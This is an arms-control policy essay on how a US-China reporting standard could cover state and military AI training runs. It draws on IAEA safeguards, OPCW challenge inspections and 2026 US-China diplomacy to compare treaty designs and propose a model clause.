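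Verifying nuclear safeguards takes a large organization. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The model also limits inspectors to the minimum information they need, and a state can insist that they read sensitive design documents on its premises without taking a copy. A compute rule could treat a military data center's usage logs the same way.

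### Paragraph 14

The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors. VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research center on disarmament, traces how the committee that negotiated the model agreement dealt with this gap. Its answer was paragraph 14, a procedure for taking material out of safeguards:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It makes clear that the material is not under an earlier promise of peaceful use only, and that none of it will go into explosives.
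2. The two sides agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when or in what circumstances safeguards will stop.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful work.

The agency has to agree only to the arrangement's timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

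Paragraph 14 is a purpose exemption, like the military exclusion in the EU's AI Act, but a state must disclose that it is using it. Under a compute rule with the same terms, an army might declare that it was withdrawing 20,000 chips from reporting for two years, without describing the model it planned to train. Other governments would then know how many chips were missing from the reports.

The exemption can still last for decades, since some submarine reactors run for more than 30 years on one load of fuel. It also matters when the exemption begins, because a later start exempts less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) discusses this as the "point of withdrawal". Fuel could leave safeguards when a plant enriches the uranium, or only when engineers load it into a reactor. A compute exemption could likewise begin when an army buys chips,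 or only when it starts a military run.

### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No state has yet completed a paragraph 14 arrangement. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear-powered submarines in 1987 but cancelled it two years later. Three countries are now in talks with the IAEA.

Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In June 2026 the three partners told the agency's Board of Governors that the talks covered the accounting zone and the approach to new sites, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. Inspectors had already visited relevant places and taken environmental samples. The partners promise that the agency will be able to confirm that nobody has diverted declared material at any stage of the submarines' lives, but outsiders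 can't judge this until they see the arrangement.

China objects to AUKUS mainly because two nuclear-weapon states would transfer highly enriched uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, and it has repeatedly put the subject on the IAEA board's agenda. The FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) called China's item politically motivated and said that the IAEA's statute lets the agency negotiate confidentially with each member. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) also opposed a parallel process.

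Britain says the finished arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action". That phrase could mean that the board must approve the arrangement or that it can simply take note of it, and the model agreement does not specify which.

Brazil opened talks in December 2021, according to the IAEA (2024). The safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina has its own version of the clause, Article 13, which provides for "special procedures". Brazil's case may be harder to check than Australia's because Brazil makes its own fuel, which gives inspectors more stages to follow. Australia has said it will receive sealed reactor units and will not enrich uranium. The negotiators have time, since Brazil's first boat is now due in 2038, 13 years late, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026).

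South Korea notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted formal consultations on its nuclear-powered submarine program, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The IAEA issued its first report on the program in November. A foreign ministry official said that the report described the IAEA as "satisfied" with South Korea's cooperation, and that talks would continue in 2027 (이, *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?*, 2026).

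The board had separate agenda items on all three programs on November 18, 2026, according to the titles of Australia's speeches in *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. InDepthNews published a critic's warning that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements would set precedents for later applicants, and named South Korea as a possible applicant.

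The clause is more than 50 years old, and governments still disagree about how to apply it. Its drafters left the details to the first state to use it, so those details are now part of a dispute about a particular military alliance. Anyone drafting a military exemption from compute reporting rules should settle the reporting form, the starting point and the approving body before any army asks to use it.

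### What the nuclear-weapon states offer

Only non-nuclear-weapon states have undertaken to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, as the opening lines of the UK's agreement with the IAEA note (UK government, 2018). The five nuclear-weapon states have instead signed voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA chooses where to inspect from the sites they make available. China's agreement applies to peaceful facilities "to be designated by China". The United States offers its facilities except those with direct national security significance.

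The United States repeated that exclusion when it accepted the Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The US version, in force since 2009, does not apply where it would give inspectors access to activities "with direct national security significance to the United States", or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides what qualifies. It may also use managed access, which lets a state hide secrets at a site while still showing inspectors that it keeps the rules.

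"An IAEA for AI" could therefore mean two very different systems. A compute regime modeled on Japan's safeguards would cover every civilian run and require notice of withdrawals for military use. One modeled on the safeguards in the United States and China would cover only the data centers that each government chose to offer. The US and Chinese governments can be expected to ask for this narrower system unless drafters specify the broader one.

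### The chemical ban and its declarations

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons. The promise covers armies, intelligence services, contractors and universities. Armed forces may still use chemicals in ways that don't depend on poisoning people, such as burning toxic rocket fuel.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has, with exact locations and quantities. It must also declare plants that have produced them since 1946, and laboratories and test sites built mainly to develop them. The OPCW's verification rules require the state to have secured its storage sites and stopped moving weapons out, except for destruction, by the time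 it declares its stocks. Separate rules require declarations from civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts.

Inspectors then visit the declared sites and watch the state destroy the weapons. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks at an army depot in Kentucky in July 2023. By then, members had destroyed more than 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents under OPCW verification.

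This is good evidence that armed forces will let foreign inspectors into their depots for years. But the weapons were mostly old, and their owners had already decided to give them up. Armed forces have much more reason to protect a new AI program that they want to keep.

A declaration can also be false. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its account. The convention has a procedure for investigating such suspicions.

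### A challenge inspection, step by step

Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, describes these challenge inspections as a complement to routine visits. The inspected state cannot veto an inspection, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one as frivolous or abusive only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

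The timetable is in the convention's verification annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Only inspectors the OPCW has specially designated for challenge inspections can take part.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site it will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of arrival in the country | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
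| Within 24 hours of arrival | The state accepts the proposed boundary of the site or suggests another |
| Within 36 hours of arrival | The state brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours of arrival | The inspectors get access inside |
| Up to 84 hours from the start of the inspection | The inspectors work, unless the state agrees to more time |
| Within 30 days of the end | The inspectors deliver their final report |

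Under managed access, the state and the inspectors negotiate how much the inspectors see. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. In exceptional cases it may let only one inspector into part of the site.

It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random and see only those. Suppose a base has 100 rooms, five of which contain banned material, and inspectors choose 20. They have about a 68% chance of opening at least one of the five. If only one room contains the material, their chance falls to 20%.

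Secret sites are not exempt from inspection, but the inspected state may protect national security in choosing how to give access. It may not use that right to conceal a breach. If it covers an object or closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room has nothing to do with the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

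The 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The convention has no such exception, so a refusal would probably violate it.

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes such a request as "uncharted territory" in its subtitle. After attacks in Syria, including one in Douma that killed about 43 people in April 2018 (Greengarden, 2020), governments and the OPCW responded with fact-finding missions and other inquiries instead.

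A state that requests a challenge inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The power to request one may still deter cheating, because a government cannot be sure that its rivals will never use it. But there is no record of how managed access performs against a state that is hiding a weapons program.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

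OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. Mauricio Baker made a more careful comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), concluding that checking AI development on thousands of specialized chips could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed before. That would require preparing methods of checking chips without exposing secrets and an early inspection system that governments could expand later.

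Other specialists reject or question the model. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House called their 2023 article *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Ian Stewart, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same year, doubted that the IAEA was the best model for regulating AI.

A common objection is that inspectors can weigh uranium, while an AI model is software that anyone with the file can copy. This objection is strong against tracking finished models but weaker against a rule on large training runs, which need thousands of chips in one place.

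A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a treaty on compute would have to keep revising its threshold, because the number of operations needed to reach a given AI ability keeps falling. The IAEA can keep the same threshold for decades because the amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has changed little since 1945.

### An equal duty without a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention could cover military sites because every member gave up the same weapons. No army had a lawful chemical arsenal to protect from inspectors, or had to fear that a rival member could lawfully keep one. But training AI is legal, and armed forces want to do more of it. A reporting rule can still treat countries equally by requiring every government to report its own training runs above the same threshold. The NPT would be a poor model for this because its duties are unequal, especially since the United States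 and China are both nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty favors.

Inspectors have a harder job without a ban. A single undeclared nerve-gas shell proves a violation, but a hall full of chips does not, because the violation would be a missing report. To find it, inspectors would have to compare the reports with what the machines did.

Some chemicals, like chips, have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The convention allows such chemicals for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. That test doesn't work for compute, because 10,000 chips is a plausible quantity for a weather model, a chatbot or a targeting system. Requiring everyone to report avoids this problem, but a clause like paragraph 14 would bring it back.

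### Accounting for calculations

Nuclear accounting methods transfer well to chips, which inspectors can count, identify by serial number and put seals on, but less well to the calculations run on them.

Suppose a state laboratory has 10,000 H100s and reports 10^26 operations for the year. At 40% of peak speed, the rate assumed throughout, the chips could have performed about 1.26 × 10^26. The difference of 2.6 × 10^25 is more than twice the European threshold and looks suspicious. At 34%, however, the chips could have performed only 1.07 × 10^26, and the difference would be 7 × 10^24, below the threshold.

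The problem grows with the size of the site. For 100,000 chips, the same uncertainty about speed comes to 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, nearly enough to hide two runs at the American threshold. Inspectors can show that a small site is incapable of a reportable run by counting its chips, but for a large site they need records of individual runs.

The records of a training run are easier to destroy than nuclear evidence. Traces of uranium can stay on surfaces for years, so the IAEA takes environmental samples. A training run leaves logs and a file of weights, and the operator can delete the logs and carry the file away on a portable drive. An inspector would need records that the state could not alter, which several proposals to verify AI training aim to provide.

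### Protecting secrets in a data center

The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules let a state cover or switch off certain items, including computers. This hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, because they are looking for chemicals. In a data center, inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves, and the same machines may contain military data and the weights of a secret model.

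Some checks don't require access to data. With every screen off, inspectors could count chips, read electricity meters and look at how machines connect to each other. Random selection would work better than at a chemical site, because a large run is spread over many machines. If a hidden run occupied 30 of a site's 100 halls and inspectors chose 10 halls at random, they would have about a 98% chance of entering at least one of those 30. They would still need a way to recognize the run once inside.

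Inspections of computing sites would also need a shorter timetable. Under the chemical rules, a state can have five days between learning which site inspectors want to visit and letting them in. Chemical residues may survive a five-day clean-up, but an operator can stop a training run in minutes. Chips are much harder to move, so inspectors on that schedule could check how many a state has but would learn little about what it had been training.

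## Drafting a shared standard that reaches state-run training

Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can reconstruct a training run, so a standard shared by the United States and China would have to rely mostly on reports. To cover state-run training, its drafters would have to decide who reports, what triggers a report, what it must contain, who receives it and what a state may withhold.

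### Who reports, what, and to whom

The early proposals put the duty to check customers on the compute provider. Egan and Heim (2023) and Heim and colleagues (2024) designed these checks for national law. Such checks miss a state that trains on its own machines (case D).

A shared standard can make the government itself responsible for reporting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, does this in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each country to report training runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". That wording covers the defence ministry, its contractors and the national laboratories without naming them. If a run goes unreported, the government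 is in breach, whoever trained the model. The operator of the computers would still prepare the reports, because it has the usage records.

A shared standard can set its threshold by the size of a training run or the size of a facility. Rivals want to know about runs, but outsiders can rarely see them. A large facility is easier to spot because it has power lines and cooling equipment. MIRI's draft uses both kinds of threshold. It bans runs above 10^24 operations, requires reports and approval for runs above 10^22, and forbids clusters larger than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed throughout, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

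Those limits suit a treaty meant to stop AI progress and are far too low for one that only collects reports. The PLA's contract with Paratera for chip time covers about 2 × 10^24 operations, enough for a training run twice the banned size.

A reporting threshold of 10^25 operations is better than one of 10^26. The largest PLA cluster in WireScreen's records cost about $55 million. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so $55 million would buy at most about 1,760 of them. That many chips would take five and a half months to reach 10^25 operations and four and a half years to reach 10^26. Under the higher threshold, the cluster's operator would probably never have to file a report.

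MIRI's draft also requires the country to open all training code and data to supervised inspection, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. No army would show a rival the data behind a targeting model. A reporting standard needs only the number of operations, the dates and the facility. The home government can use the customer's name to question the customer, but a rival government could do little with it except add it to a sanctions list, so China would have good reason to refuse to share it.

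Proposals differ on who should receive the reports. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has the custodians of large computers report their totals to both a domestic agency and an office of a new international agency. In MIRI's draft, a joint technical body shares information about declared runs with the US and Chinese governments. Each home government could instead collect the reports and pass on a summary. The government could then falsify the reports, but armies are more likely to accept this arrangement.

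Managed access and the notice procedure in paragraph 14 both support a rule that a state may withhold details of a training run but must disclose that it is withholding them. The rule also needs a limit on how many runs a state may treat this way, or states will withhold details of every run.

### How the other side could check

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellite images, energy data, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers need little or none. Inspections need the suspected country's permission. A third group depends on special hardware, such as chips that report their own location.

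Only the methods in the first group work in case D without the army's consent. An army can turn inspectors away, but it can't easily hide the 125 megawatts that 100,000 H100s would draw, though it can hide what the electricity is used for.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) covers projects that involve states and argues that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. This is encouraging for civilian data centers but much less so for military ones, because the state will refuse access to them.

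*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of checks meant to keep the inspected work confidential. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The layers are largely independent, so a cheating state would have to defeat several of them. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and soldiers in either country could go to prison for blowing the whistle on a classified training run.

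Work from 2026 has not closed the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chip export controls depend on an ability to verify how buyers use chips after the sale, which the controls do not provide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies verification and enforcement mechanisms for international agreements.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) addresses armed forces most directly. It calls for infrastructure to monitor and verify compute use in military AI development across participating countries. Its case rests partly on the hypothesis that compute tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally. This seems doubtful, because the military adaptation of DeepSeek V3 estimated earlier would use too little compute to reach any threshold discussed here, including MIRI's.

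### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of the AI commitments that both governments have published mentions compute reporting. In 2025 the two sides mostly bargained over trade and chips. AI became a formal subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during the visit, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit describes a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but a Council on Foreign Relations analysis found that the trade mechanisms from the summit appeared to leave AI and military technology "outside the room". The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned talks the first AI dialogue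 between the two countries under the Trump administration.

The closest thing to agreed text comes from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

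Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round, but neither government appears to have published a result. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. Unlike those warnings, compute reports are supposed to arrive before something goes wrong, but officials could use the same dialogue to exchange them.

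The one item on military AI is weaker than agreed text. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, but no military agreement is mentioned (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding concerns only the use of AI, so an army could keep a human in every decision and still train as many models as it liked.

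The two governments' wider positions differ. China's 2021 position paper on military AI urged major powers to be prudent and not to seek absolute military advantage. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative claims that all countries have equal rights to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organization, and a year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). None of the Chinese documents calls on states to report military compute.

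The United States launched its own non-binding declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, which China has not joined. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected centralized global governance of AI. Trump took the same position in Shenzhen, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) report.

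A new world agency therefore looks out of reach while Trump is president. A two-country exchange of reports might still be possible, since it needs no agency. AsiaOne expects the leaders to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Five designs

The table shows how each design would treat the four test cases. "In" means the other country learns of the run in some form.

| Design | A. Ministry rents | B. Contractor rents | C. State firm or university | D. State's own machines |
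|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Out | Out, if the exemption covers contractors | Civilian runs in, military runs out | Out |
| Size trigger blind to status | In | In | In | In |
| Facility declarations | Chips in, run and ministry unseen | Chips in, run and contractor unseen | Chips in, run and user unseen | Chips in, if military sites count |
| Confidential channel | In, with few details | In, with few details | Military runs in with few details, the rest in full | In, with few details |
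| Capped exemption | Out on closed machines, otherwise in | Out on closed machines, otherwise in | Depends on which machines the state closes | Out up to the cap, then in |

#### Full exemption

Both governments could quickly agree to a standard that exempts military models, because neither military would have to report anything. The states would owe no reports and so could not cheat, but a company could avoid reporting a civilian model by describing it as military. The deception would become apparent only when the model appeared in a civilian product.

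Either government might still refuse if the exemption extended to contractors. Washington would worry that a Chinese lab with one PLA contract could drop out of the reports altogether. Beijing could make the same complaint about American labs, four of which signed Pentagon contracts in 2025.

#### A size trigger blind to status

Here every run above the threshold produces a report, so nobody has to decide whether the run is military. That is a large advantage for a drafter worried about military-civil fusion.

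Scher and colleagues cite a military precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. During the 1980s, American officials said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but they relied on seismic estimates that many seismologists thought were too high. Estimates of training compute could cause a similar dispute, because they also depend on guesses, in this case about how heavily the chips were used.

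A hidden run might be discovered because a site uses far more power or buys far more chips than its reports explain, or because an insider reports it. A run split between sites would be harder to spot, so the standard has to apply to the run's total compute across all sites.

The Pentagon would object that its reports reveal the pace of its programs. China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and its officials have long argued that openness hurts the weaker side more. It could refuse to report training runs on the same grounds, since it has far less compute than the United States.

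#### Facility declarations without customer names

Under this design, owners declare their large computing sites and the capacity of each, but not their customers or jobs. A university would declare a cluster that serves both biologists and missile designers like any other, and nobody would need to separate civilian users from military ones.

The threshold is hard to set. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in about 290 days. It would draw only about 1.25 megawatts by the power figures used earlier, and analysts could not distinguish it from an ordinary warehouse in satellite images. A threshold of 10,000 chips would be easier to police but would miss the smaller site.

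Outsiders are more likely to catch an undeclared large site than any other violation, because they can observe its construction, power supply and chip deliveries. But they cannot tell whether the chips at a declared site are training a new model or running a finished one to answer soldiers' questions.

Washington would not want to list the locations of its classified cloud regions, since an adversary could use them to choose targets. Beijing would hesitate to declare smuggled chips because American officials could use the declaration to tighten export controls. Declaring capacity by province or state, in H100-equivalents and without brand names, would ease both problems but make the figures harder to check.

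#### A separate confidential channel

A shared standard could send reports of state training runs to a small security-cleared office and reports of civilian runs through the ordinary route. If the office belongs to the home government and shares nothing abroad, the rival government learns nothing, and state runs are in effect fully exempt, although the home government has better records of them. The drafter therefore has to decide what the office shares with the rival, which might be a yearly compute total or the number of runs.

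Another possibility is a sealed record. A computer can reduce a full report to a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the report. When a training run begins, one government gives the other this code. If there is a dispute later, the first government can produce the report, and the other can check that it matches the code. This prevents a government from rewriting its records afterwards, but not from filing a false report.

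Cheating could be detected only if a leaked document contradicted the totals, or if civilian and confidential runs together added up to more computation, or much less, than the country's chips could perform. Mixed runs in case C would cause arguments, because each government would be tempted to report them through the confidential channel. Intelligence agencies on both sides may also object that even a count of sealed records reveals how many runs they conduct.

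#### A capped exemption

Each state could exempt a fixed amount of its computing capacity from reports and visits. The state would choose which machines to exempt, so states would not have to agree on a definition of "military". It could also do military work on the remaining machines, but it would have to report any large runs there.

Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents for each country. At the assumed speed, these could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, enough for about a dozen runs of 10^26 operations each. The cap would cover 4–5% of China's estimated compute but less than 1% of America's. The United States could keep its weapons computer, El Capitan, closed and stay well within the cap, while leaving the far larger Argonne systems open for civilian science. Amazon's planned government regions, at up to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, would far exceed the cap. The United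 States would ask for a cap in proportion to each country's compute, and China would insist on equal numbers.

Cheating means keeping more closed machines than the cap allows. Inspectors can confirm the number of chips at open sites, but they cannot prove that no others exist. A fixed cap also loosens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, the same closed machines could do what would take nine times as many today.

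### A model clause

The clause below combines a size trigger blind to status with a limited right to withhold details. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. Each Party shall report to the other every training run of more than 10^25 operations that takes place on its territory, or that an organization headquartered there carries out elsewhere.
2. This duty covers government bodies, armed forces, intelligence services and their contractors.
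3. The report shall give the expected number of operations, the dates and the facility. It is due within 30 days of the run passing 10^25 operations, and need not name the customer or describe the model.
4. For a run that serves only an armed force or intelligence service, a Party may instead report the number of operations alone, in the following January. Such runs may not exceed 5 × 10^26 operations a year in total. If anyone else later uses the model, the Party shall supply the missing details within 30 days.

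Paragraph 1 includes a neutral version of the headquarters test, so that a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia is still covered by China's duty. The January date in paragraph 4 matters because a report filed during a training run would reveal roughly when the run began. The amount of compute withheld is about what 40,000 H100s could deliver in a year.

#### A contractor with civilian and PLA work

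A hypothetical private company in Shenzhen rents 20,000 H100-class chips from a Chinese cloud provider. It uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that interprets satellite images, and plans to sell the model to map-makers and the PLA. The run lasts about 217 days and passes 10^25 operations on day 15, so Washington should have a report by day 45. The report will not mention the PLA and doesn't have to, because the run is reportable whether or not the company is a military supplier.

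The company then uses another 10^24 operations to adapt the model for the PLA Rocket Force. This is below the reporting threshold, so Washington receives no report. It knows the size of the starting model but not how the model was changed for the Rocket Force.

Beijing could claim that the whole run served only the PLA, but that would use up 1.5 × 10^26 of its yearly allowance on a commercial product and leave less for real military runs. Once the company sold its first map, the missing details would have to be provided, and the company's advertising could reveal a failure to provide them. The European AI Act's military exclusion has no such consequence for a false label.

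#### A US laboratory training for the Pentagon

Suppose an American AI company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model solely for the Pentagon, in its own data center. In January the United States would report that number and nothing else. If the company trained a second model of the same size that year, the total of 6 × 10^26 would exceed the limit, and Washington would have to report one of the two in full. A military model of 10^27 operations, the scale that David Sacks attributes to leading models, would not qualify for paragraph 4. The Pentagon would surely fight over this limit more than any other figure in the clause.

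The result is the same at Lawrence Livermore, whether the contractor or the government's own staff carry out the run.

If the Pentagon had the company adapt a commercial model, which is closer to current practice, the ordinary reports would already cover the original training run. They would cover the adaptation only if it used more than 10^25 operations, as heavy reinforcement learning might.

Each country would need its own laws and institutions to carry out the clause. A U.S. president can order the Pentagon and the Energy Department to report, but would probably need a statute to bind private companies. A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. In China, the Central Military Commission would presumably collect the PLA's reports itself.

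### Would either side report its military runs?

The obvious objection is that a government that wants a secret model can leave the run out of its report, and in case D no provider's records would reveal the omission. MIRI's draft has the same problem. Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects in member countries as one way the agreement could fail, although they think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025. Under their Article III, a council of the United States and China approves challenge inspections, and its active decisions require consensus. Read on its own, the article seems to let either government block an inspection of itself.

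Defenders of a shared standard can correctly reply that partial coverage still narrows what a state can hide, but a defence planner would not find this very reassuring. Suppose a country has 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and reports and visits to civilian sites account for 2.2 million of them. A rival that would otherwise have to allow for secret training on any of the 2.5 million can then concentrate on the remaining 300,000. Those chips could still perform about 3.8 × 10^27 operations a year, enough to train nearly four models of the size Sacks describes.

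Military-civil fusion makes a standard that covers only civilian companies and universities more valuable in China. Such a standard would capture the PLA's large training runs on their computers without anyone having to identify the runs as military. The PLA could avoid reporting only by moving these runs to its own computers, which would cost money and require purchases and buildings that others could notice, or by having civilian providers misreport them.

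The United States would be more likely than China to be caught filing a false report, however, because no Chinese reporter could sue the PLA to obtain its AI contracts, as Biddle did with the Pentagon's. Satellites and chip-sales data partly make up for this difference, but Washington has a fair reason to demand facility declarations as well as reports on training runs.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a US-China pause in frontier AI, a harder bargain than a shared reporting standard, and helps show when cheating would be worthwhile. The pause is sustainable if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a hidden project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. In Gan's example, the pause lasts through month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much,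 though the exact months depend on the numbers chosen.

A reporting standard should give armies less reason to cheat than a pause would, because it doesn't restrict how much they train. An army that hides a run gains secrecy but no extra computing. The exception is the yearly limit on secret training in paragraph 4, which gives an army a reason to lie if it wants to exceed that limit. If the drafter sets the limit well below what either army already trains in secret, the first reports will probably be false.
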